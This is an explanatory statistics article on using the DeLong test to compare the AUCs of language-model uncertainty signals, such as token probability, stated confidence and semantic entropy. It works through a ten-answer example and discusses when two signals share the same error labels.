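# Using the DeLong test to compare uncertainty signals from language models

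## What does the AUC of an uncertainty signal measure?

The DeLong test is a statistical test for the difference between two areas under the ROC curve (AUCs) that come from the same cases. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published it in 1988 for use in medicine, where the cases are patients and the question is which of two diagnostic markers, such as two blood proteins, better separates the sick from the healthy. People who study large language models now face a similar problem. A model gets some questions wrong, often in the same fluent tone as its correct answers, and researchers have found many ways to give each answer a number that should be high when the answer is wrong. Such a number is called an uncertainty signal. Given two signals and a set of answers marked right or wrong, researchers want to know which signal better identifies the errors and whether the difference would hold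 on new questions.

### Where the signals come from

The earliest signal is the token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. The others take an extra step to extract.

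The simplest way to get an uncertainty signal is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes one way to obtain this stated confidence, in which the model sees the question and its own full response, then gives a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is that the response is correct. A related method, P(True), asks the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false. The evaluator then uses the probability of the token that stands for "true" instead of the written verdict.

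Some signals need several answers to the same question. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took one answer from a Llama model at a low temperature (the setting that governs how random the sampling is) and then drew twenty more at a higher one. An agreement score is the share of such samples that match the first answer. Matching is harder when the wording varies, since "ten cents" and "0.10 dollars" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples into clusters that share a meaning and is computed as −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the samples. In natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50 if eight of ten samples mean one thing and two mean another, and zero if all ten mean the same thing.

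One can also train a predictor of correctness on answers whose labels are known. Its inputs may be the language model's internal activations or other signals. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), for example, fits logistic regressions and random forests to a mixture of stated confidence, other uncertainty scores and statistics about neighbouring questions.

Most of these numbers are confidences, where a high value means the answer is probably right. Subtracting each confidence from one reverses its order, so that a higher value of every signal means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

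### The ROC curve

When the AUC is applied to a language model, answers replace patients, errors replace the disease, and the uncertainty signal replaces the marker. An answer's error label usually comes from comparing it with a reference answer, much as a biopsy might establish whether a patient has the disease. For example, in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as right if its overlap with the reference was at least 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences.

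The rest of this explanation uses ten invented answers, four wrong (w1 to w4) and six right (r1 to r6). Signal A is one minus the token probability, and signal B is one minus the stated confidence.

| Answer | Error label | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | wrong | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| w2 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| w3 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| w4 | wrong | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| r1 | right | 0.35 | 0.10 |
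| r2 | right | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| r3 | right | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| r4 | right | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| r5 | right | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| r6 | right | 0.01 | 0.05 |

To use a signal as an alarm, we pick a threshold and flag every answer that scores at or above it. With signal A and a threshold of 0.30, we flag w1, w2, w3 and r1. That is three quarters of the wrong answers (the true positive rate) and one sixth of the right ones (the false positive rate). A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The AUC is the area under this curve.

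The curve for signal A is a staircase that starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that it flags no answers. Lowering the threshold flags the answers in the order w1, w2, r1, w3, r2, r3, w4, r4, r5, r6. Each wrong answer raises the curve by 1/4, and each right answer moves it 1/6 to the right. Each right answer therefore adds a column 1/6 wide under the curve, and the column's height is the share of wrong answers already flagged. The heights are 2/4 at r1, 3/4 at r2 and r3, and 4/4 at r4, r5 and r6, so the total area is 0.833.

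### The area as a count of pairs

We can also get that number by counting pairs, and the DeLong test builds on this method. Each column's height is the share of wrong answers that lie above one particular right answer, so adding up the columns amounts to counting pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs, and a signal orders a pair correctly when the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty. Under signal A, w1 and w2 lie above all six right answers, w3 lies above five (all but r1), and w4 lies above three. That makes 20 correct pairs out of 24, or 0.833.

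Statisticians know this count as the Mann-Whitney U statistic, a tool from the 1940s for comparing two groups of measurements. In general, let X₁ to Xₘ be the uncertainties of the m wrong answers and Y₁ to Yₙ those of the n right answers. Then

AUC = (1 / mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)

where ψ is 1 if Xᵢ is greater than Yⱼ, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if Xᵢ is smaller.

A tied pair counts as half a point, and signal B has many ties because the model stated only three different confidences: 80, 90 and 95 percent. w2 is higher than all six right answers, so it scores 6. w1 is higher than four and tied with two, so it scores 4 + 1 = 5. w3 and w4 are each tied with four right answers and lower than the other two, so they score 2 each. The total is 15 of 24, an AUC of 0.625. Half a point is what a coin toss would score on average for a tied pair, and it also matches the area under the curve. When the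 threshold passes a tied group of wrong and right answers, the curve moves up and across at the same time, and the resulting diagonal cuts the rectangle of tied pairs in half.

The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn right one, with a tie counting as one half. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark of signals for automatic grading, uses this orientation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define the AUC as the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. This gives the same number if ties count as one half, because reversing the scale and swapping the two classes cancel out. Many papers call the same quantity AUROC.

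A signal that ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one has an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the signal ranks right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones more often than not. Taparia and colleagues measured how much a model's answers changed in meaning across paraphrases of a question. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, this signal had an AUC of 0.761 on trivia questions and 0.334 on grade-school mathematics problems.

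### What the order leaves out

The count depends only on which of two values is larger. Squaring or halving every value of signal A leaves the same 20 pairs in order. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUC. The AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, the match between a confidence and the actual frequency of right answers. In the example, the model gives a confidence of 95 percent for six answers, but only four of them are right, which is poor calibration. If it had given 65, 60 and 50 percent instead of 95, 90 and 80, it would have been much better calibrated, but the AUC would still be 0.625.

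A signal can also be well calibrated and have a poor AUC. A signal that gives every answer the value 0.4, the error rate of the ten answers, is perfectly calibrated over the set but has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Calibration and AUC can diverge almost as much in measured signals. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored sixteen methods on trivia answers from a small Qwen model. The method with the lowest calibration error (0.406) also had the lowest AUC (0.366). A score based on perplexity, a form of token probability, had the second-highest calibration error (0.739) and the third-highest AUC (0.710).

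Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize the AUC for this, and consider it less interpretable than calibration and less useful in deployment. Their criticism seems right for a user who reads "90 percent" on a screen and decides whether to act on it. It is less persuasive when someone wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a batch to a human reviewer, since which answers are sent depends only on their order.

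AUC also doesn't depend on the proportion of errors, so when errors are rare, a signal with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose each right answer in the example appeared ten times. Signal A would still have an AUC of 0.833, but the alarm at 0.30 would flag ten right answers instead of one, along with the same three wrong answers.

### A gap between two AUCs

Even so, the field mostly measures ranking. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of these, 146 tested their signals against correctness, and 81 of those 146 reported only ranking metrics, such as the AUC. Xia and colleagues used the AUC as one of the two primary metrics in their experiments.

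A claim that one signal is better than another is therefore very often a claim that its AUC is higher. The gap can be wide or narrow. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a predictor trained on the activations of the small model Gemma 3 4B reached an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports a narrower gap, with an average AUC of 0.820 for a signal computed from the first token of the answer and 0.793 for the best competing signal that needs repeated samples.

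The size of a gap between two AUCs is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers it is based on. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares signals on 99 trivia questions. For a DeepSeek model, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.956 and P(True) had 0.920. For Anthropic's Sonnet, P(True) was higher, at 0.959 compared with 0.937 for stated confidence. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.909, which means 90 right answers and nine wrong ones, or 810 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Its AUC gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 29 of those pairs. Each wrong answer is in 90 pairs, so a single error that scored high on one signal and low on the other could account for the whole gap.

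The result from the ten invented answers is even more fragile. Signal A leads signal B by five pairs in 24, a gap of 0.208. Leaving out w3 shrinks the gap to 0.111, and leaving out w2 instead widens it to 0.278. Another ten questions from the same source would have given a different gap, possibly one in favour of B. We therefore need to test whether the choice of questions alone could explain the 0.208. The test estimates how often a sample of this size would put the two signals at least this far apart if they ranked errors equally well over all the questions that might have come up. This requires a standard error of the gap that accounts for both signals having scored the same ten answers.

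## How does the DeLong test compare two signals?

When two signals score the same answers, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together. A batch of questions with blatant errors raises both AUCs, and a batch with subtle errors lowers both. Part of this shared variation cancels in the gap between them:

Var(AUC_A − AUC_B) = Var(AUC_A) + Var(AUC_B) − 2 · Cov(AUC_A, AUC_B)

The covariance is the hard part to estimate because a test set yields only one AUC per signal, and a single pair of numbers is not enough to compute a covariance.

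Radiologists faced this problem in the early 1980s when they compared imaging methods on the same patients. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) assumes that normal distributions underlie the ratings, and uses a table to convert the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between their AUCs. The method in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) requires neither the assumption nor the table. It estimates the covariance between the AUCs from the test set, by splitting each AUC into contributions from individual cases.

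### Placement values

We can also count the pairs behind each AUC one answer at a time. Signal A ranks the wrong answer w3 above five of the six right answers, so w3 has a placement value of 5/6 under signal A. It ranks the right answer r1 below two of the four wrong answers, so r1 has a placement value of 2/4.

An answer's placement value is the share of answers of the other class against which the signal ranks it correctly, with ties counted as one half. With ψ as before, the definitions are

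V₁₀(i) = (1/n) · Σⱼ ψ(Xᵢ, Yⱼ) for the wrong answer i

V₀₁(j) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ψ(Xᵢ, Yⱼ) for the right answer j

For the ten answers they come to:

| Answer | Signal A | Signal B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| w2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| w3 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| w4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Mean of the wrong answers | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.208 |
| r1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
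| r2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| r3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| r4 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| r5 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| r6 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Mean of the right answers | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.208 |

The wrong answers' placement values average to the AUC, and so do the right answers', because both averages use the same 24 pair scores. Each signal now has ten placement values, one per answer, instead of a single AUC, so the two signals' values can be correlated across answers.

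Counting pairs is slow on a large test set. With 10,000 wrong and 10,000 right answers, there are 100 million pairs per signal. In 2014, Sun and Xu found a faster method that uses ranks, and Xu Sun's page, *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015), gives the code. The method ranks all the answers together from lowest uncertainty to highest, then ranks the wrong ones among themselves. Under signal A, w3 is seventh among the ten answers and second among the four wrong ones, so five right answers lie below it and its placement value is (7 − 2)/6. Tied answers each get the average of the ranks they occupy, which reproduces the half points. Under signal B, w1 shares ranks 7 to 9 with r1 and r4, so its overall rank is 8. Its rank among the wrong answers is 3, so its placement value is (8 − 3)/6 = 0.833. For a right answer, subtracting its rank among the right answers from its overall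 rank and dividing by m gives one minus its placement value. Sorting takes up nearly all the computation, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers instead of its square.

### From placement values to a standard error

The more the placement values vary, the more the AUC depends on which answers happened to be in the sample. If all wrong answers had nearly the same placement value, replacing them with similar wrong answers would barely change the AUC. But if some had a value of 1 and others 0.3, the AUC would depend heavily on how many of each the sample included.

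The method measures this spread separately in the two classes. For signals A and B, the wrong answers give

s₁₀(A, B) = 1/(m − 1) · Σᵢ [V₁₀ᴬ(i) − AUC_A] · [V₁₀ᴮ(i) − AUC_B]

This is an ordinary sample covariance, and putting the same signal in both places gives that signal's variance. The divisor is m − 1 because the deviations are from a mean estimated on the same m answers. Collecting the variances and covariances for all signals gives a matrix S₁₀. The right answers give a matrix S₀₁ in the same way, with the divisor n − 1. The estimated covariance matrix of the AUCs is then

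S = S₁₀/m + S₀₁/n

Dividing by m and n turns the variance of single values into the variance of their mean. The test adds the two parts because sampling wrong answers and sampling right answers are separate sources of variation.

In the example, the variance of signal A's AUC is 0.0556/4 + 0.0417/6 = 0.0208. For signal B it is 0.1181/4 + 0.0375/6 = 0.0358, and the covariance of the two AUCs is 0.0648/4 + 0.0125/6 = 0.0183. The variance of the gap between the AUCs is therefore 0.0208 + 0.0358 − 2 × 0.0183 = 0.0200.

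For two signals, the last column of the table gives the same result with less work. The differences in placement value have a sample variance of 0.0440 among the wrong answers and 0.0542 among the right ones. Dividing these by the number of answers in each group, four and six, and adding the results gives 0.0110 + 0.0090 = 0.0200. The square root is the standard error of the gap, 0.1415. We can also see from the differences that nearly two thirds of the variance comes from w3 and r4, the two answers on which the signals disagree most.

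The formula for a single signal is older than the 1988 paper. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, traces it to the "structural components" that the statistician Pranab Sen introduced in 1960. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, proved that the DeLong interval and the Mann-Whitney interval due to Sen are identical whenever the sample has no ties. Textbooks list the two as if they were different, and at least one published study compared them as competing methods.

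### Why the gap is approximately normal

Computing a p-value from the gap and its standard error requires knowing the shape of the gap's distribution. Under the central limit theorem, an average of many independent terms is approximately normal. The theorem doesn't directly apply to placement values, because they aren't independent. In the example, all four wrong answers are compared with the same six right answers, so one unusual right answer shifts all four placement values.

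The way around this comes from the theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding worked out in 1948. A U-statistic is an average of some function over all possible combinations of cases, and the AUC is one, since it averages ψ over all pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Imagine comparing each wrong answer with every right answer that could ever have come up, instead of with the n in the sample. Call the resulting ideal placement value p(Xᵢ). It depends on that one wrong answer and on nothing else in the sample, so the ideal placement values of different answers are independent. Define q(Yⱼ) likewise for the right answers. Then

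sample AUC − true AUC = (1/m) · Σᵢ [p(Xᵢ) − true AUC] + (1/n) · Σⱼ [q(Yⱼ) − true AUC] + remainder

Both sums are averages of independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies to them. Doyle-Connolly and Michael explain in *Nonparametric Estimation of the AUC of an Index with Estimated Parameters* that the remainder shrinks faster than the averages. With a hundred times as many answers, the averages typically become ten times smaller and the remainder a hundred times smaller. The remainder hardly matters in a large sample, so the AUC is approximately normally distributed.

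Subtracting signal B's decomposition from signal A's gives a decomposition of the gap, so the gap is also approximately normal. The exception is a degenerate difference, where the averages cancel and leave only the remainder. This can happen with signals trained on labelled answers.

The ideal placement values are unknown, so the DeLong method uses the sample variances of the observed ones. It also drops the small term of the exact variance that comes from the remainder. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) measured the effect in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. They simulated pairs of classifiers with equal true AUCs and ran both the DeLong test and a version with an unbiased variance estimate on 20,000 test sets per setting. A test at the 5 percent level should reject equality in 5 percent of these test sets. With 50 cases in each class, a correlation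 of 0.6 between the scores and true AUCs of about 0.86, the DeLong test rejected in 4.5 percent and the unbiased version in 4.9 percent. Chen and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter in practice.

### The test on the ten answers

The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

z = (AUC_A − AUC_B) / √(S_AA + S_BB − 2·S_AB) = 0.208 / 0.1415 = 1.47

If the true AUCs are equal, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The two-sided p-value is 2 · [1 − Φ(|z|)], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here it is about 0.14, so if the true AUCs were equal, about one sample in seven would give a |z| at least this large. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is 0.208 ± 1.96 × 0.1415, or −0.07 to 0.49, which includes both a large advantage for signal A and a small one for signal B.

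A one-sided test would halve the p-value to 0.07, but it is valid only if the evaluator decided to test whether A beats B before seeing which AUC was higher.

Ten answers can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few for the normal approximation. By the same method, the 95 percent interval for signal A's own AUC runs from 0.55 to 1.12, although no AUC can exceed 1. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) divides by m and n where the 1988 method divides by m − 1 and n − 1. That change moves the p-value here from 0.14 to 0.10, but it would make almost no difference with thousands of answers.

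### What pairing buys

If an evaluator overlooked the pairing and treated the two AUCs as independent, the covariance would drop out, the standard error would be √(0.0208 + 0.0358) = 0.238, and z would fall to 0.88 (p ≈ 0.38). The estimated correlation between the two AUCs is 0.67, and accounting for it reduces the variance of the gap from 0.0566 to 0.0200. If each signal had its own set of questions, each set would have to be almost three times as large as the shared one to reach the same precision.

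The DeLong test detects a difference between two signals more often when the signals are more strongly correlated. Hossain and Sumi (2013), in *Comparing Two Diagnostic Processes*, simulated two diagnostic markers with true AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80 on 40 sick and 40 healthy patients. The test detected the difference in 33 percent of simulated samples when the markers had a correlation of 0.25 within each group, 41 percent when it was 0.50, and 66 percent when it was 0.75.

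Signals from language models can be far more alike than that. Walz and colleagues compared five of them with a generalization of the DeLong test that accepts graded correctness scores as well as yes-or-no labels. Two of the five summarize the same similarities among repeated samples. On 11,322 trivia answers from GPT-3.5, with one of the correctness scores, these two both had a generalized AUC of 0.681, and the test still rejected equality at the 1 percent level. With another correctness score, the leading signals on the same questions were the answer's token probability, at 0.715, and semantic entropy, at 0.713. The test didn't reject equality for that pair, although the gap was larger. A gap too small to show in the third decimal can be statistically significant if two signals rank almost every answer alike. Such a small gap is unlikely to affect anyone's choice of signal, so it makes sense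 to report the gap and its confidence interval along with the p-value.

### Three or more signals

The matrix S has a row and a column for every signal, so the method extends beyond two. Let θ be the column of AUCs, and let L be a matrix in which each row describes a comparison, or contrast. For three signals, the row (1, −1, 0) stands for the first AUC minus the second. The test statistic is

Q = (Lθ)ᵀ · (L S Lᵀ)⁻¹ · (Lθ)

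If all the true contrasts are zero, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the rank of L S Lᵀ. That rank is normally the number of linearly independent comparisons. With two signals there is one contrast, and Q is z², which is 2.17 in the example.

Four signals, A to D, have six pairwise differences, but the three that involve A determine the other three. For example, the difference between B and C is the difference between A and C minus the difference between A and B. The test of equality among four signals therefore has three degrees of freedom. If L contains all six rows, L S Lᵀ has no ordinary inverse, and the analyst needs to either keep three independent rows or use a generalized inverse.

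A contrast can compare averages of several AUCs as well as single pairs. The statistician Hemant Ishwaran published code for the test with an example in which five radiologists rated their suspicion of advanced prostate cancer in 99 patients. One contrast compares the average AUC of readers 1, 2 and 3 with the average of readers 4 and 5, and another compares reader 4 with reader 5. The joint p-value is 0.036, which is evidence that at least one of the two contrasts isn't zero but doesn't show which. The test also doesn't assess whether readers 1, 2 and 3 differ among themselves, because neither contrast compares them.

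A researcher with five uncertainty signals will usually want to know which ones differ, which takes ten pairwise z-tests. At the 5 percent level, a false positive is much more likely across ten tests than in one. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which uses the paired DeLong test as its main test for AUC differences, suggests adjusting the p-values for this, for instance with Holm's method. Holm's method compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

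### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis of the two-signal test is that the true AUCs are equal:

H₀: AUC_A = AUC_B

The null hypothesis is that the two signals have equal AUCs over the whole population of answers from which the test set comes. This doesn't mean the signals are equally good, because signals with very different ROC curves can have the same AUC.

Suppose signal C puts half of the wrong answers above every right answer and scatters the other half at random among the right ones. Its AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Signal D puts half of the right answers below every wrong answer and scatters the other half at random among the wrong ones, so its AUC is also 0.75. With signal C, a reviewer can catch half the errors without any false alarms, but has to check practically everything to catch them all. With signal D, a reviewer can catch every error with false alarms on only half the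 right answers, but no threshold catches a useful share of errors without false alarms. The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of one third. The null hypothesis of the DeLong test is true here because the AUCs are equal, even though a team with little time for review should prefer C and a team that must catch every error should prefer D.

Hossain and Sumi simulated similar crossing curves. With 80 patients in each group, two true AUCs of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.75, the DeLong test rejected in 5.6 percent of samples, about as often as it should when the true AUCs are equal. A permutation test that compares the whole curves rejected in 61 percent. It seems odd to describe the DeLong test as having little power in this setting, as they do, because there is no difference in AUC to detect. Someone who cares about one region of the curve needs a different measure or test.

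Failing to reject the null hypothesis isn't evidence that the two signals have equal AUROCs either. With the ten answers, the test would usually fail to detect a true advantage of 0.2 for signal A.

### What the test requires

The derivation relies on four conditions:

- Each answer has one error label, and both signals are scored against it.
- The answers are independent draws from the population of interest.
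- The signals were fixed before anyone looked at the test answers.
- Both classes contain enough answers for the normal approximation.

The method can subtract placement values answer by answer because both signals share the same label for each answer. If the two signals come from different generated answers to the same question, one answer may be right and the other wrong, which makes the subtraction meaningless. Both signals must also have a value for every answer. Ishwaran's code, for example, requires every reader to have rated every patient, so if a language model sometimes declines to state a confidence, those missing values have to be dealt with before the test is run.

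Independence matters because the formula treats every answer as new information. Entering each of the ten answers twice leaves both AUCs and the gap of 0.208 unchanged, but the standard error falls to 0.094 and the p-value drops from 0.14 to about 0.03. Including several questions about the same passage can have a similar but smaller effect.

The third condition, which Chen and colleagues stress, is that the DeLong test compares two fixed models on a common test set that played no part in training them. The variance formula accounts only for the draw of test cases. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this condition with ten-fold cross-validation, which uses every case once for testing and nine times for training. They compared pairs of models with equal expected performance, so every rejection was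 a false positive. On an ecological dataset, the DeLong test rejected in 21 percent of runs, and in 77 percent when they repeated the cross-validation thirty times. The same caution applies to a prompt for stated confidence if someone used the test answers to pick the best of several wordings. A signal may still contain randomness, as an agreement score does, but the procedure that produces it, including the number of samples, has to stay fixed.

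Whether a sample is large enough for the test depends mostly on the number of answers in the smaller class, which for a capable model is the wrong answers. Kampf and colleagues found that with ten cases per class and a true AUC of 0.92, nominal 95 percent DeLong intervals contained the true value only 79 percent of the time.

When a language model is evaluated, the evaluator chooses the questions, but the model's performance determines how many answers are wrong, and therefore m and n. The DeLong formula treats m and n as fixed. Kampf and colleagues derived intervals for a single AUC that allow for randomness in m and n. With 2,000 cases, the average length was 0.0412 for the new intervals and 0.0414 for DeLong's, so treating m and n as fixed makes little difference in a large test set. With 20 cases, the new intervals did much worse than DeLong's.

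The DeLong test allows ties, so the signals don't have to be continuous. The abstract of the 1988 paper describes a variable on a "continuous or graded scale", and ψ counts each tied pair as half a point, which carries through every step of the calculation. The radiologists in Ishwaran's example mostly gave round numbers such as 5, 10, 25 and 50, much as language models do when they state their confidence.

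## When do two signals share the same error label?

The DeLong test requires both signals to apply to the same answer, so that they share one error label. Medical studies meet this condition almost automatically, because a patient has one diagnosis no matter which blood protein the laboratory measures. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so two signals for one question may belong to different answers.

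### One output, two signals

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used a design that meets the condition. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model wrote the letter of its answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, in a single output. The other signal was the probability of the letter token in that same output. Each question therefore had one letter, one error label and two signals, and the DeLong test could compare them:

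| Model | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

All nine p-values were below 0.001, and the AUC gaps ranged from 0.14 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's abstract gives slightly different AUCs for stated confidence, 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini, and its figures cover 2,487 questions instead of 2,522. These differences are too small to explain gaps of 0.14 or more, but they could change the result of a closer comparison.

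Asking for a confidence may have changed some of the answer letters, since a model can respond differently to a longer prompt. Any such change affected both signals equally, so the comparison is still valid, but the result applies only to answers given under this prompt. The stated confidences were also coarse, mostly multiples of five above 80, which made ties more likely.

The same design works for any number of signals. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalyses published results for one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, on four benchmarks. Each of the 11,019 answers has one accuracy label and a value for each of the 35 signals, so the two signals in any of the 595 possible pairs share the same labels.

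### When the confidence prompt changes the answer

Many evaluators obtain the two signals from separate prompts, one that asks only for an answer and one that asks for an answer and a confidence. Suppose signal B in the ten-answer example came from such a second prompt, and the model changed two of its answers there. It got question w3 right and question r4 wrong. Accuracy is 60 percent under both prompts and no value of either signal has changed, but the comparison now depends on whose answers supply the labels:

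| Source of the error labels | AUC of A | AUC of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, for both signals | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.208 |
| Second prompt, for both signals | 0.667 | 0.813 | −0.146 |
| Each signal's own prompt | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.021 |

In the first row, high confidence about w3 lowers signal B's AUC, even though the answer B scored was right. The same problem affects signal A in the second row. The last row scores each signal fairly on its own answers, but the two AUCs measure success at different tasks.

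Models often change their answers when each signal is obtained with a separate prompt. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) used separate prompts for token probability and stated confidence to study seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models chose the same option under both prompts on about 90 percent of the English questions but only 73 percent of the African-language ones, and on as few as 45 percent for one model. Grimbly therefore scored each signal on the answers from its own prompt, and noted that scoring both on the token-probability prompt's answers would be invalid wherever the answers differ. Token probability scored 0.83 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, compared with 0.68 and 0.55 for stated confidence. Both gaps may partly reflect the changed answers.

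One fix is to keep only the questions where both prompts give the same answer. The two signals then share the same error label, but the remaining questions may not represent the original set, because a model is more likely to give matching answers on some kinds of question than on others.

Fixing the answer before asking for the confidence is better, as Grimbly suggests for future work. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They first had the model answer a medical question. In a second prompt, they repeated the question and its answer and asked the model to reply with only a score from 0 to 100 for how certain the answer was. The model had no opportunity to replace its answer, so the stated confidence can share an error label with the token probability from the first step.

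### Votes and reruns

Signals that use repeated samples raise a further problem, because the samples can supply a new answer as well as a new signal. In Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, four models each answered 94 diagnostic quizzes twenty times. Han and colleagues paired each signal with what they call a representative answer:

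| Signal | Answer that supplies the label |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated in the first reply | First reply |
| Share of replies that agree with the majority | Majority vote |
| A score based on the entropy of the replies | Majority vote |
| Mean confidence of the majority's replies | Majority vote |
| Top Weighted Score | Option with the highest weighted score |

The Top Weighted Score multiplies each option's share of the replies by the mean confidence stated for it and takes the highest product. The option with the highest product can differ from the majority option. If eleven replies choose A with a mean confidence of 70 and nine choose B with a mean of 90, A has the majority but B has the higher weighted score, 40.5 to 38.5.

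Claude 4.5 Sonnet's first reply was right in 46 cases and its majority vote in 52, so the error label changed in at least six cases. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Confidence in the first reply had an AUC of 0.706, and the majority share had an AUC of 0.668. Han and colleagues computed a DeLong interval for each AUC, which is valid because each signal has its own full set of labels. A DeLong test of the difference between the two AUCs would be invalid, because it requires both signals to share the same labels.

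The change of label also complicates their explanation of another result. For the same model, the AUC was 0.706 for the first stated confidence and 0.636 for the mean. They suggest that sampling variability may explain the first reply's advantage, and that averaging may blur differences between cases. Both are plausible, but the two AUCs also measure how well the signals detect errors in different answers. The three signals whose error label is based on the majority vote don't have this problem. For example, a DeLong test could compare GPT-5's entropy score (0.755) with its mean confidence (0.659).

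An evaluator can generate one answer, label it, and use repeated samples only to compute a signal. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) does this with the model's first generated answer. An agreement score then has to count the samples that match the labelled answer, even if most samples differ from it. The evaluator can rerun the model at a higher temperature to get these samples, but two signals no longer share the same error label if the evaluator labels the rerun's answer for one and the original answer for the other.

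Semantic entropy is a borderline case because it describes the whole set of samples. If eight sampled answers are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", the entropy is 0.50 whichever answer is labelled, while the agreement score is 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Lyon". Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) excluded semantic entropy from their comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, partly because they wanted to measure uncertainty about the model's actual response. The DeLong test can still compare semantic entropy with any other signal on the same labelled answers. The comparison is fair even if semantic entropy does worse because it doesn't depend on which answer the model gave.

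An evaluator can also make the whole case the unit of analysis. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran a diagnostic agent five times on each of 551 patient cases and summarized its correctness and its signals over the five runs. The consistency of the five diagnoses had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for a score based on token probability (DeLong test, p = 0.0011). Both signals were evaluated against the same label for each case, with 499 cases labeled right and 52 wrong. The result therefore applies to a system that diagnoses each patient five times, which uses about five times as many tokens as a single run.

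### Missing confidences

A model sometimes refuses to state a confidence or states it in a form that the evaluator's software can't read. If the evaluator drops those questions for stated confidence but keeps them for token probability, the two AUCs come from different sets of answers.

The dropped questions are rarely a random selection. In Grimbly's English data, the token-probability prompt got 71 percent of questions right where the other prompt produced a readable reply, but 48 percent where it didn't. In the African languages, the confidence prompt was behind in accuracy by 33.4 to 35.4 percent when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but slightly ahead on the questions where both replies were readable.

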